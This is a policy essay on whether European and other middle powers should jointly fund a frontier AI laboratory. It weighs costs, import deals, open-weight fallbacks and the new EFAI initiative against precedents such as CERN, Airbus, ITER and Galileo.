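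The leading developers' budgets suggest that about $49 billion a year for a ten-member group is not extravagant. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026)) and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. Much of this spending goes to serving customers, and a young public laboratory would have few. But customers also bring in revenue, which for Anthropic was $16.3 billion in the first half, whereas taxpayers would have to fund the partnership for years before it earned much.

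### The argument for a partnership

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country that relies on American or Chinese models becomes dependent on suppliers that can restrict service, copy sensitive data or raise prices. If it avoids those models, they argue, it falls behind economically and militarily. The June 2026 directive, issued seven months after the memo, gave a concrete example of the danger of dependence. The danger of falling behind is less certain, because it depends on how much better the best models are than the alternatives.

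Their next premise is that no middle power can afford to stay at the frontier on its own without a wartime economy. The estimates above support this. At $41 billion a year, the cost would be more than ten times South Korea's public budget for its frontier programme.

They then compare four options, in a table they adapted from a proposal called *An Airbus for AI*:

| Option | At the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
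|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Nearly, several months behind | No, the supplier can cut access | Yes, at first |
| Adopt open-weight models | No, more than six months behind | Partly | Yes |
| Back national champions | No, efforts are fragmented | Partly | No, each country pays for everything |
| Join a partnership | Yes | Yes | Yes, members share the cost |

The partnership comes out best in every column, but Abecassis and colleagues added that row themselves, and it assumes the plan will work as intended. The other rows describe existing options with all their known faults. A fairer entry for the partnership under "At the frontier?" would be "possibly, after several years". The verdict on open-weight models also looks too harsh. Elsewhere the memo mentions a lag of only three months in some capabilities, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an average lag of about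 four months since January 2026.

The case for pooling rests on compute, researchers and data. The memo assumed five gigafactories by 2027, but the first are now due in mid-2028, and separate sites do not form a single training cluster. The claim about researchers relies on a count, which is weak evidence of who would move. The argument about data is more convincing. Most training text is already public, and the expensive part is material that experts write or label, which partners could pay for once and all use.

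Finally, Abecassis and colleagues argue that even a partnership that missed the frontier would leave behind trained people, good datasets and useful infrastructure. That is probably true, but national programmes can produce those things for much less. Abecassis and colleagues concede in the memo that only models competitive with the frontier would reduce members' exposure to dependency and weakness.

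### Can better choices replace scale?

The partners would have far less money than the leading developers, so the argument depends on their making up the difference with better research choices. Abecassis and colleagues propose "strategic bets" on new algorithms, especially for reasoning and reliability, through many small exploratory projects and a few large training runs. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier with less money.

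These examples support only the weaker claim that a company can follow the frontier efficiently, because the memo itself places both companies' models below it. Mistral has since lost more ground and fallen behind the Korean start-up Motif.

Searching for better methods also takes a lot of compute. About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, or $4.5 billion, went on work other than final training runs, much of it on searching for methods that work at scale. The joint European laboratory's 100 million GPU-hours a year would cost about €200 million at €2 an hour, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on that work. Leicht, an AI policy analyst, also objects that the search for a new approach benefits from scale, that any new approach will probably need large infrastructure to matter, and that the leading developers have introduced several themselves without losing their lead.

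Important ideas can still be discovered with little computing power. In 2017, Google researchers trained the first transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on a single machine with eight GPUs. But they published the design, and the companies that gained most from it were those that could afford to scale it up. A joint laboratory that made a similar discovery would have to keep it secret until it had built a frontier model, even though every leading developer would want to hire its researchers.

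The bet is more reasonable for goals that the leaders neglect. Hospitals and power companies may prefer a slightly weaker model whose behaviour they can verify, and a public laboratory does not need to win consumers. It could lead in reliability without matching the leaders' scale. That would be useful, but it would not give members a general model as capable as the best American one.

### Negotiated imports and a $500 billion alternative

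In an earlier essay on importing AI, Leicht argued that middle powers need frontier models but cannot build them, so they should negotiate for them. Under this "compute for access" proposal, governments would sign long-term agreements with American developers and cloud companies. The agreements would combine data-centre projects with guaranteed service for public bodies and fair terms for private firms.

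Leicht proposes a different protection for each risk. Customers need software that lets them change suppliers if prices rise. They need inference from several companies and places in case a developer cuts supply by moving scarce chips to more profitable work, because inference can't be stockpiled. To prepare for a complete cut-off, they need secure domestic machines for national security work and a weaker model from a dependable ally. Mistral could supply that model for Europe.

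Leicht also warned that a national champion can do harm by failing slowly. A government that has invested a few hundred million in one will hear that all is going well, wait another year or two, and perhaps push domestic companies to use an inferior product.

The June directive led to a different essay, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), which estimates what a serious attempt at a frontier model would cost a coalition over four years.

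| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, with data centres | $275–300bn |
| Cheaper electricity, payments to host regions and other measures to keep public support | $80bn |
| About 3,200 staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65bn |
| Rented chips and existing public supercomputers at the start | $25bn |
| Purchase of existing companies' teams and technology | $25bn |
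| Electricity supply and grid improvements | $13bn |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3bn |

The items add up to $486–511 billion, which Leicht rounds to $500 billion. Ten equal members would each pay $12.5 billion a year, two and a half times the estimate above. Leicht's figure is higher mostly because the coalition buys all its data centres in advance and pays to keep the project popular.

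Leicht admits that the figures might be far off, and some look low. Three million Blackwell chips equal about 7.5 million H100s, which OpenAI would pass in early 2027 if its compute kept growing fourfold a year. The coalition would need less compute because it would have few customers, but it would still be far behind by its fourth year. Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, reports that Anthropic alone has $518 billion of compute commitments that it largely cannot cancel, though these may run for longer than four years.

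The United States could refuse to export the chips even if the coalition had the money to buy them. Leicht proposes that the coalition respond by threatening to withhold supplies that American chipmakers need, such as the Dutch company ASML's lithography machines. This would use up Europe's strongest bargaining position on a single project.

Leicht's view has changed, though less than the essay's title suggests. Access deals remain the "best shot", and the essay predicts that governments will not pay for the project. But Leicht now thinks that sceptics dismissed it "too readily". Leicht has also become more critical of weaker models, arguing that if Washington restricts access to frontier models, a model several months behind is no substitute, and followers can no longer learn from the leaders' products. If access stays open, Leicht argues, importing is cheaper. Leicht would still encourage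 developers of weaker models through ordinary economic policy, but not through a large joint project.

That choice is too stark, because a loss of access can be temporary. The directive interrupted access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and a longer interruption could last a few months. A model four months behind would be very useful during such a gap. The objection is much stronger against spending tens of billions on a model that trails the frontier, because open-weight models already provide something similar for free.

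### Cheaper forms of control

Woodward and Rogoyski accept that access is unreliable but still advise most states not to train frontier models. They recommend several layers of protection, starting with public control of inference. Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and a programme to test models and train specialists costs tens of millions a year. Together, these measures would cost a small fraction of one member's share of a frontier programme.

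They advise important users to have two independent suppliers and an open-weight fallback, and to practise switching between them. The state should store the fallback's weights itself, since a foreign hosting service can close as easily as the developer's own service. The state also needs suitable chips to run the model. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for its Kimi K3, one of the strongest open-weight models. A small government could afford that for a few sensitive services, but not for its whole economy.

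Woodward and Rogoyski also mention a precedent that complicates their advice. The United States never cut its allies off from GPS, but the possibility that it might led Europe to build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. The comparison supports building an alternative even when the supplier is an ally. But a frontier model has to be replaced by a more expensive one within a year or two, while a navigation satellite works for many years.

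Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) allows for more variety between countries and describes four approaches:

- Specialise in a part of the supply chain that others cannot do without, as the Netherlands does through ASML. This takes years of investment and a good guess about future demand.
- Align with the United States or China in return for access, as the United Arab Emirates has done. This is fast, but leaves the country exposed if its partner's priorities change.
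- Share infrastructure, research and bargaining with other countries, as the EU does. This requires trust and discipline among the members.
- Hedge by combining several foreign suppliers with selected domestic capacity, as Japan does. This takes a lot of technical skill and may annoy every supplier.

Chatham House states that the EU "will not become a frontier AI leader" and values sharing mainly as protection against isolation and coercion. The directive, issued four months after the paper, weakened the case for alignment with the US because America's closest allies lost access along with everyone else. The approaches can also be combined. ASML gives the Netherlands something to offer in exchange for access, and the EU can share computing sites while its members use several suppliers.

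Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) comes closest to a compromise with Abecassis and colleagues. Under its proposed "modular sovereignty", countries would pool large training runs, computing sites and testing, but each would control its own applications. Members could still use American and Chinese technology, because the aim is to preserve a choice of suppliers. Brookings proposes concentrating on AI for industry and critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as its price. It sees little commercial reason to build another general model when Chinese ones are nearly free.

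Brookings expects even this more modest aim to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, the same order of magnitude as Leicht's project, and acknowledges that existing European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Its most practical suggestion is to use public purchasing. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so half a percent of that would equal all €10 billion of public money planned for the gigafactories. Long-term orders would give developers income they could borrow against. Brookings also rejects Leicht's idea of threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, because the threat would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

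### The facts that divide them

These authors disagree less about costs than about the future. A simple calculation makes their assumptions easier to compare. Let B be the yearly value to the group of having a frontier model instead of its best fallback. Let q be the share of the time that foreign access is cut off, and s the chance that the group's own model really is at the frontier. As insurance against a cut-off, a programme that costs C a year is worth buying if

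q × s × B > C

If C is $49 billion, s is one half and access fails for 19 days a year, q is about 5% and B must exceed $2 trillion a year, about a tenth of the EU's GDP. If access is cut off half the time, B must be only about $200 billion, or roughly 1% of GDP. The calculation leaves out sales of the model and any diplomatic influence, but it shows why people who agree on the price can reach opposite conclusions.

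The value of the best model over the second best varies greatly by task. Customers do pay for the best. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*), although free models were only months behind. Some of that growth reflects convenience and brand. A British and American government test of Kimi K3, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe, is more direct evidence. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. Even so, the gap in cyber work can be very large when the average lag is only four months. The gap matters much less for sorting security alerts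 or summarising documents.

The main evidence on access is the June directive, which supports both sides because Washington imposed it suddenly but soon lifted it. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a strong reason to oppose another cut-off, but Washington overrode that interest in June. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked. Brookings thinks Washington might also respond to a joint programme with conditions on chip exports, so the programme could bring about some of the restrictions it was meant to insure against.

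Open-weight models determine how good the fallback is. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, compares them to a rubber band that keeps pulling other countries back towards the frontier. Späth argues that as long as this continues, most states can get sufficient AI without training frontier models, and only the United States and China are in a race to be first, but limits this claim to "for now".

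The supply of free open-weight models may not last. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they may find it hard to keep giving away models that cost more each year. Meta and Alibaba have already become less open. In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia and others publicly defended open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied on the other side.

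Stored parameters would keep working if open releases stopped, but they would fall further behind the frontier. At the frontier's present pace, a country now four months behind would be 16 months behind after a year. Leicht thinks even a fully funded coalition would need about two years to deploy a frontier model, so governments that waited for open releases to end before starting would have an outdated fallback for a long time.

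## What governments need before they back a joint laboratory

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the closest yet to the partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose, though far smaller. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. They agreed to create a laboratory before agreeing how much each would pay.

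### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI pools public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). The laboratory will be a non-profit run as a public-private partnership. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. This sum includes technology as well as money, and the American chipmaker AMD is a founding industrial partner, according to DYD's *AMD w projekcie EFAI z udziałem Polski* (2026).

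The governments will mostly contribute time on their supercomputers. Paperjam's *IA* reports that they still have to settle exactly what each state will commit. Telecompaper puts the initial funding at over €1 billion. If that includes the €800 million, a little over €200 million is left for the public side. At €2 an hour, €200 million buys 100 million GPU-hours, the amount the laboratory is supposed to receive every year. The governments may be counting only the running costs of machines they already own, or only the first year or so. Either way, the total is weak evidence of new public money.

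EFAI's private partners have promised about €160 million a year for five years. Mistral raised €3 billion, nearly four times that total, in a single round in September 2026, according to Monitor's *Evropa ne zaostaja, Mistral zbral sveže tri milijarde evrov*.

EFAI's advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute (Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026)). Advisers can help the laboratory choose better projects, but it also needs someone with the authority to move computing time from one team to another.

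IDEAS also belongs to the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (ELAI), a virtual institute, separate from EFAI, that links research centres in 17 countries. Nauka w Polsce's *Instytut IDEAS współtworzy superlaboratorium AI z najlepszymi ośrodkami w Europie* (2026) reports that in November 2026 ELAI won a Commission competition for a pilot project. ELAI could complement EFAI by connecting existing groups while EFAI gives a few of them much more compute, but the two could also compete for the same researchers.

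EFAI appears to have grown out of the Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, welcomed that plan in its commentary *Frontier AI initiative* and suggested including Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If EFAI is the same project, it gained five countries, all in the EU, and started at least eight months late.

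### What 100 million GPU-hours can do

The figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year comes from Le Fil IA, a news site whose articles AI agents write and publish without human review, so it needs confirmation. If it is right, the laboratory will have the equivalent of about 11,400 GPUs running continuously, nearly half of what Germany's Jupiter can provide. That is also about a seventh of the cluster South Korea plans for its new frontier programme, if the European GPUs are similar to H100s.

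If the laboratory spent a whole year's computing hours on one model, at the efficiency SK Telecom achieved with A.X K1, the run would take about 0.7 to 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a seventh to a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. That would leave no hours for experiments. If the hours were spread over several countries' machines, a single run could not use them all.

The same hours would be enough for about 40 to 55 training runs the size of A.X K1's. That is a respectable number for testing new designs, because many ideas that fail at large scale already show problems at this size.

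Telecompaper describes EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models, while Le Fil IA says it will study new AI architectures, such as models of the physical world. These world models learn, for example from video, to predict how surroundings change, which could help robots plan their movements. The two descriptions are compatible if "frontier" means research at the edge of the field. EFAI would have no hope of matching the best American models at this scale, but searching for new architectures is a much more reasonable goal.

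CFG described the forerunner in similar terms. It aimed to develop models that were more reliable and more complementary to human skills, and its non-profit form was supposed to protect researchers from commercial pressure to release products quickly. Once private investors could take over a promising result, the initiative would hand it to a company. The laboratory would therefore partly serve to launch start-ups, which raises the question of which country gets them.

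### The companies' pledge at the same summit

Eight European companies (Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens) made a separate pledge in Paris on the same day to run joint projects to speed up AI development, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators Summit* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes the plans: Mistral and ASML are to develop European computing capacity; BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will set up large centres to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots; and BMW, Siemens and Mistral will build models for vehicle design and safety simulations.

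The French presidency, which hosted the summit, estimates that these projects could add up to €150 billion a year to European GDP by 2030–2035. That would be about 0.8% of the EU's output, which is a lot for projects from eight companies. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects together worth more than €3 billion.

None of these sums belongs to EFAI. The companies do not need seven governments to agree on a common laboratory, so their plans are likely to survive a political quarrel more easily. But they will choose projects that help their own businesses, and other firms and the public have no guaranteed access to the results.

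### Four precedents

Supporters of joint AI laboratories often cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or the aircraft maker Airbus. The fusion reactor ITER and the satellite navigation system Galileo are less favourable comparisons.

| Project | Agreement | First major result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Convention signed by 12 states in 1953 | First accelerator in 1957 | Over 1 billion Swiss francs a year now |
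| Airbus | Franco-German agreement in 1969 | First aircraft in service in 1974 | About $18bn of subsidised finance up to 2006, by the US government's count |
| ITER | Agreement signed by seven members in 2006 | First plasma planned for 2016; research operation now planned for 2034 | About €5bn planned, now well over €20bn |
| Galileo | EU approval in 2002 | Planned for 2008, first services in 2016 | About €3bn planned, roughly €10bn by the late 2010s |

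All four produced or are still building something that no single European member would have paid for alone. But frontier models go out of date much faster than particle accelerators or aircraft designs, which stay useful for decades, so delay does much more harm and members must keep agreeing to pay.

### A shared threat

The political threat was clearest in the case of Galileo. European governments relied on GPS, which the American military controlled. In December 2001 the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to NATO defence ministers to object to a European rival, and EU transport ministers approved the project three months later. American opposition seems to have strengthened the case for Galileo, at least in France.

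The threat faded in June 2004, when the United States signed an agreement with the EU to make GPS and Galileo compatible. Galileo survived because the EU had already made it a common programme, but it took another 12 years to offer its first services.

The June 2026 directive created a similar threat in AI, and at the Paris summit Ursula von der Leyen justified investment by pointing out that the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies. But nineteen days without Fable 5 may not be enough to keep governments committed to a programme for ten years. The seven founders also face different risks. Poland relies heavily on American troops and weapons, so a dispute with Washington could harm it much more than slower progress in AI would.

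Galileo's eight-year delay did not make it obsolete, because the service it had to match changed slowly and a navigation system with the accuracy of 2002 was still useful in 2016. A laboratory that matched the best AI models of 2026 eight years late would have built an obsolete system. Governments would therefore have to keep up their commitment even when access to American models was good and the project looked unnecessary.

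### A fair return for each payer

Airbus gave each partner country a visible part of the aircraft. British factories made the wings, German ones much of the fuselage and Spanish ones the tailplane. Workers in Toulouse assembled the first model, the A300. Governments lent money for development and got it back through a charge on each aircraft sold, if enough sold. Ministers could defend the spending by pointing to local jobs and possible repayment.

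Sharing work between sites can also cause delays and financial losses. In 2006 engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse found that they had used incompatible versions of their design software for the A380, and cables that fitted in the digital design were too short for the aircraft. The problem helped delay deliveries by about two years, and Airbus's parent company expected the delays to reduce its profits by about €4.8 billion up to 2010.

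Countries that build an aircraft together can each make a different part, but an AI model is harder to divide because its main training run needs one team and one large computing cluster. Members can still share out other work, such as preparing data in different languages, testing safety and working with local hospitals or factories. A government that hosts neither the team nor the cluster will want something else in return for its money.

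CERN avoids part of the problem by charging members in proportion to national income. If seven governments split compute costs of €200 million a year in proportion to GDP, Germany would pay roughly €73 million and Luxembourg about €1.5 million. CERN also tracks how much each member's companies earn from its contracts and gives some help in bidding to firms from countries with a low return. This reduces efficiency much less than promising every country a fixed part of the machine.

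EFAI's governments contribute mostly machine time, much as ITER's members supply most of the reactor as finished components. At ITER, one late delivery can delay everyone. GPU-hours are easier to exchange than magnets, but they differ between machines. Finland's LUMI supercomputer uses AMD chips and Jupiter uses Nvidia's, and software tuned for one often runs poorly on the other. A fair exchange rate would have to depend on each machine's measured performance on the laboratory's own work.

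Private partners also need a return. Companies were supposed to finance two-thirds of Galileo's deployment and earn the money back from users. Because GPS was free, the companies did not expect enough revenue, and the partnership collapsed in 2007. The EU budget then paid for almost everything. EFAI's private partners face similar competition from free or nearly free Chinese models. If they lose interest, the governments will have to find another €160 million a year or shrink the laboratory.

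### Agreement on site and leadership

ITER's members were deadlocked for about a year and a half over whether to build the reactor in France or Japan. They settled on Cadarache in southern France in June 2005, after the EU offered Japan compensation. Japan would pay about a tenth of the construction cost but receive a fifth of the staff posts, a larger share of contracts and European support for a Japanese director-general.

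The fusion project could survive the delay because no competitor was about to finish a reactor. The largest AI cluster, at its recent pace, grows about sixfold in 18 months. If governments spent that long arguing about the site, a joint cluster of fixed size would lose about five-sixths of its size relative to the largest cluster.

EFAI avoids the worst of this by using supercomputers that already exist, but its compute therefore starts out scattered. Its researchers still need to work closely together, and all seven governments would like the tax revenue, jobs and prestige that a headquarters brings.

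CERN's founders chose Geneva in 1952 over sites in Denmark, France and the Netherlands, partly because Switzerland was central and politically neutral. For an AI laboratory, neutrality matters less than cheap electricity, a good grid connection and a city where experienced researchers already live. The best arrangement might be to put the computers in Finland and the researchers in Paris, which would also let two countries benefit from hosting the laboratory.

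CFG recommends a director who can build a research institute quickly and keep political support. It cites Matt Clifford's role in founding the UK AI Safety Institute as a partial model. His example is useful for speed, but he had to satisfy only one government, while EFAI's director would have to satisfy seven, as well as the Commission and the investors. If governments use the post to compensate a country for losing the site, as ITER's did, they may not get the best candidate.

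### Guaranteed access to results

A government gains from joining only if membership gives it enough that it could not get by staying out. If Vᵢ is the yearly value of the results to country i and cᵢ is its contribution, the condition is

Vᵢ(member) − cᵢ > Vᵢ(non-member)

Suppose the results are worth €40 million a year to each of the seven countries, and each pays €29 million, an equal share of €200 million. If only members can use the results, each gains €11 million by joining. If the laboratory publishes everything, a country that stays out gets the same €40 million for free, so it has no reason to pay unless the project would collapse without its contribution.

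CERN's members have solved this problem even though their convention requires them to publish their results. Time on the accelerators is scarce, and membership gives a country influence over the programme, jobs at the laboratory and access to contracts. An AI laboratory could likewise publish its models and reserve compute, training posts and early access for members. In the example, those benefits would have to be worth at least €29 million a year to each country, which is plausible if many young researchers learn to run large experiments.

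Using a strong model also requires chips. A physicist can read a CERN paper at no cost to CERN, but a ministry that sends a model a million requests a day uses chips that someone has to provide. Members who want protection against a cut-off therefore need a legal right to the weights (the trained parameters), a copy on their own territory and enough chips to run it. A promise of service from the host country would leave them in much the same position as Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

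### Security of model weights

Keeping copies in seven countries makes access more secure but also makes the weights easier to steal. A model the size of A.X K1 takes up about a terabyte, so it fits on a portable drive. A spy who copies it gets everything the members spent years developing, and the theft can't be undone.

Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is a closer model than CERN for sharing sensitive technology, since CERN's convention rules out work for military purposes and its scientists publish. Galileo has an open signal and an encrypted service for police, armed forces and other users whom governments authorise. Each participating state has an authority that controls access to the encrypted service under common EU security rules. A joint laboratory could divide its models the same way, publishing most and restricting those with dangerous abilities, for example in cyberattacks.

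Stolen model weights are harder to contain than a stolen Galileo receiver, which helps only its holder and can be countered by changing the keys, because the weights keep working on any suitable hardware. Preventing theft would require fewer copies, strict control of the machines and background checks on staff. Shared scientific supercomputers with hundreds of outside users are poorly suited to these controls. CFG also warns that the laboratory's research would attract spies, and wants the laboratory to do security-sensitive work in-house.

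These precautions would mostly be excessive for EFAI's first projects, because a laboratory that describes itself as open and trains small experimental models has little worth stealing. The founders should settle the rules before that changes, since a member that has paid for years will not easily accept its nationals losing access to the model weights.

### Ownership and licensing

ITER's agreement gives every member a free licence to use knowledge from the project for fusion research, including knowledge that other members produced. Members still own the knowledge they brought to the project, though they have some duties to license it. This works well because ITER will not sell electricity, so its members can leave most commercial questions until they build their own power stations.

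An AI laboratory could produce something valuable within a year. If EFAI develops a good world model and a start-up in Munich takes it over, taxpayers in six other countries will have helped to finance a German company. The laboratory could keep some of the start-up's shares and return the proceeds to its members. It could also license the model to several companies, although investors usually pay more for exclusive rights. Alternatively, the company could repay the public contribution from its sales, under an arrangement like Airbus's repayable loans.

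Industrial partners complicate this further. A chip company that contributes hardware will mainly want software that runs well on its chips, which is compatible with open publication. A model developer might want exclusive use of the results. The founders would do better to write down what each private partner will receive for its contribution before the laboratory produces its first result, because agreement will be harder once every partner knows what it is giving up.

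Another danger is that one of the leading developers could buy the Munich start-up. If the buyer were American, the seven governments would have paid to increase the concentration that worried them. A clause giving all members a permanent licence would limit the damage, though the researchers could still leave.

### Chips under US export rules

Airbus began with a similar dependence. The first A300s flew with engines designed by General Electric, and European governments accepted this because a good aircraft with American engines was more useful than a wholly European one that nobody would buy. The dependence still mattered decades later, when IranAir ordered 100 Airbus aircraft in December 2016. Airbus needed American licences to deliver them because they contained American parts, and it had delivered three when the US government withdrew the licences in 2018.

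A joint laboratory would depend on American chips even more. The seven founders can buy them freely now only because the US Commerce Department does not enforce its licence requirement against them. The department might well object to a cluster of several million GPUs whose stated purpose was to end dependence on American developers, though it would have little reason to object to 11,400.

AMD's role as a founding partner helps with supply and gives at least one American company a reason to lobby for EFAI, but it doesn't bind the US government. In October 2026 Germany also announced a cooperation with Nvidia, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros, to bring in more chips for training and using AI. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) considered such a cooperation sensible but no substitute for European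 hardware and software. They thought Europe's best chance of catching up was in specific applications.

Members can reduce the risk by buying chips early, keeping spares and writing software that works on more than one make of chip. These steps can't replace a supplier for long. Airbus could offer British engines from Rolls-Royce on its later aircraft, but Europe has no comparable source of advanced AI accelerators.

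### Fast decisions

CERN's members are bound by a treaty, which the founders took more than a year to ratify after signing. Each member has one vote in CERN's council, and most decisions need only a simple majority, though members usually look for consensus. ITER's council needs unanimity for its most important decisions, so any of its seven members can veto them.

EFAI plans to start in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after its launch, which is very fast by these standards. This is possible because it would use existing machines and a non-profit organisation. A treaty would take longer but would make it harder for a new government to stop paying. EFAI has for now chosen the faster but less certain route, and national commitments are still open.

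The more important decisions come after the laboratory starts work. When an experiment works, researchers at a leading developer can get many more chips for it within days, while a public laboratory that needs seven approvals would lose months. CFG recommends against requiring consensus. It also thinks mixed-nationality research teams could make it easier to move resources to the best project, because fewer countries would see a reallocation as their loss.

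Governments could vote once a year on the budget and broad aims, then let the director allocate compute. They would need to tolerate some unpopular results, such as a year in which one country's team gets most of the GPU-hours. Airbus had about 30 years of divided management before its partners merged their operations into one company in 2001, but an AI laboratory would need that central authority from the start.

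### Rules for joining and leaving

Britain has left or considered leaving two of these projects. It helped plan the first Airbus but withdrew in 1969 because it doubted that the aircraft would sell. The company Hawker Siddeley kept making the wings at its own risk, and Britain returned as a full partner in 1979. By then the commercial risk was much lower, so the British government had benefited from waiting.

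Britain's departure from Galileo went worse. The country had contributed about £1.2 billion, but when it left the EU it lost access to the encrypted service and its companies lost the right to do security-related work. The EU also moved a backup security centre from southern England to Spain. The British government considered building its own system for several billion pounds but dropped the idea in 2020.

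ITER tries to prevent early departures. Members other than the host could not leave during the first ten years, and a member that leaves still owes its share of construction costs. CERN has looser rules. Spain left in 1969 and rejoined in 1983 without much harm to the laboratory.

A commitment of three or four years seems more realistic for a joint AI laboratory than one of ten, and is long enough to buy a cluster and use up most of its value. A ten-year commitment would reassure the other members, but few governments would sign one for a technology that changes so quickly. A member that leaves early should pay the rest of its share of the cost of the chips. It can keep copies of the models it helped to finance, since it would be almost impossible to verify that it had deleted them.

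Governments that join late should pay mainly for current equipment, because a model from three years ago may be worth almost nothing. At CERN, by contrast, some of the old tunnels and accelerators still serve the newest machine. Low entry fees would make it easy for Canada or Britain to join EFAI later, but if the fees are too low, governments will wait for others to take the risk, as Britain did with Airbus.

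### One exclusive consortium

Much more ambitious designs try to meet these conditions by restricting who may develop advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one international institution be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop it. Member states would jointly support the institution, share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on the most advanced training runs elsewhere. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks.

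MAGIC is meant to prevent a catastrophe from an uncontrollable AI system, and independence from American suppliers is at most a side effect. A moratorium would remove the competition that makes delay so damaging for EFAI. It would also prevent free-riding, since a country outside the consortium could not wait for a competitor to publish something similar.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside the hardest question, which is whether states would agree to the moratorium. The United States and China would have to give up their companies' lead and trust inspectors to detect secret training runs. Middle powers cannot start such a consortium alone, because their promise not to train frontier models would bind almost none of the developers that train them.

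MAGIC would also concentrate all frontier training in one institution. Its defenders can reply that many governments would share control of it, and that this matters more than the number of laboratories. But that defence depends heavily on the voting rules. If a few large states controlled the council, smaller members would have little control over the laboratory and no alternative supplier.

### A partnership led by the United States

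Haydn Belfield's 2025 paper on four institutions for frontier AI proposes a less sweeping plan, in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs together in a large public-private partnership. Belfield argues that the partnership could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than projects led by large technology companies or single states. The other three institutions are domestic regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement that would deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation.

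This design handles chip supply better than any European plan. Access to advanced chips is one of the main reasons allies would join. The partnership could start with American companies that already know how to train frontier models, so European members would need to contribute money, researchers and perhaps electricity, but wouldn't have to build the whole industry first.

The weakness of a joint laboratory is the power of its leading member. American law would probably apply to the largest clusters and to most of the staff, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026. The American-led F-35 fighter programme shows the risk. Turkey joined in 2002 and invested over $1 billion, but the United States removed it in 2019 after Turkey bought a Russian air-defence system. Turkey lost both its aircraft and its place in the production chain. The other allies mostly supported the American security concerns.

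A treaty could give allies copies of the weights and a vote on exports. The United States would then be limiting its own companies in return for contributions it largely doesn't need, so it might demand a great deal from its allies. Belfield's plan would appeal to a middle power that mainly fears Chinese dominance or unsafe AI, but it would do much less for one whose main worry is another export restriction from the US Commerce Department.

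### The Canada–Germany Sovereign Technology Alliance

Canada and Germany have taken a looser approach. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, their digital ministers signed a joint declaration on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance. They want to cooperate on compute, research and skilled staff, and to reduce their countries' dependence on a few foreign suppliers. They have left room for other like-minded countries to take part.

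A declaration of intent needs no common site, voting system or fixed budget, so two governments can sign it quickly. It can help companies find customers in both countries and let researchers use each other's machines, while each government keeps its own industrial policy. But it does not oblige either government to pay for a project that mainly benefits the other, as a frontier laboratory would.

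The alliance may be most useful as a step towards something larger. Germany belongs to both the alliance and EFAI. Canada has strong AI institutes, a national developer in Cohere and its own fears about depending on the United States. A small agreement on shared experiments would show whether the two countries can exchange compute and data without long negotiations, before anyone spends billions.

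### Pax Silica and the American framework

The United States offers its allies its own partnership, Pax Silica. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but did not sign. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February.

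The declaration is not binding, and members may still build their own models or laboratories. Governments are interested because they expect trusted partners to get American chips and investment more easily. In return, Washington wants them to keep sensitive technology away from China and coordinate their supply chain policies. A country that has built its data centres, export controls and investment rules around this arrangement will have a lot to lose if it later annoys the United States.

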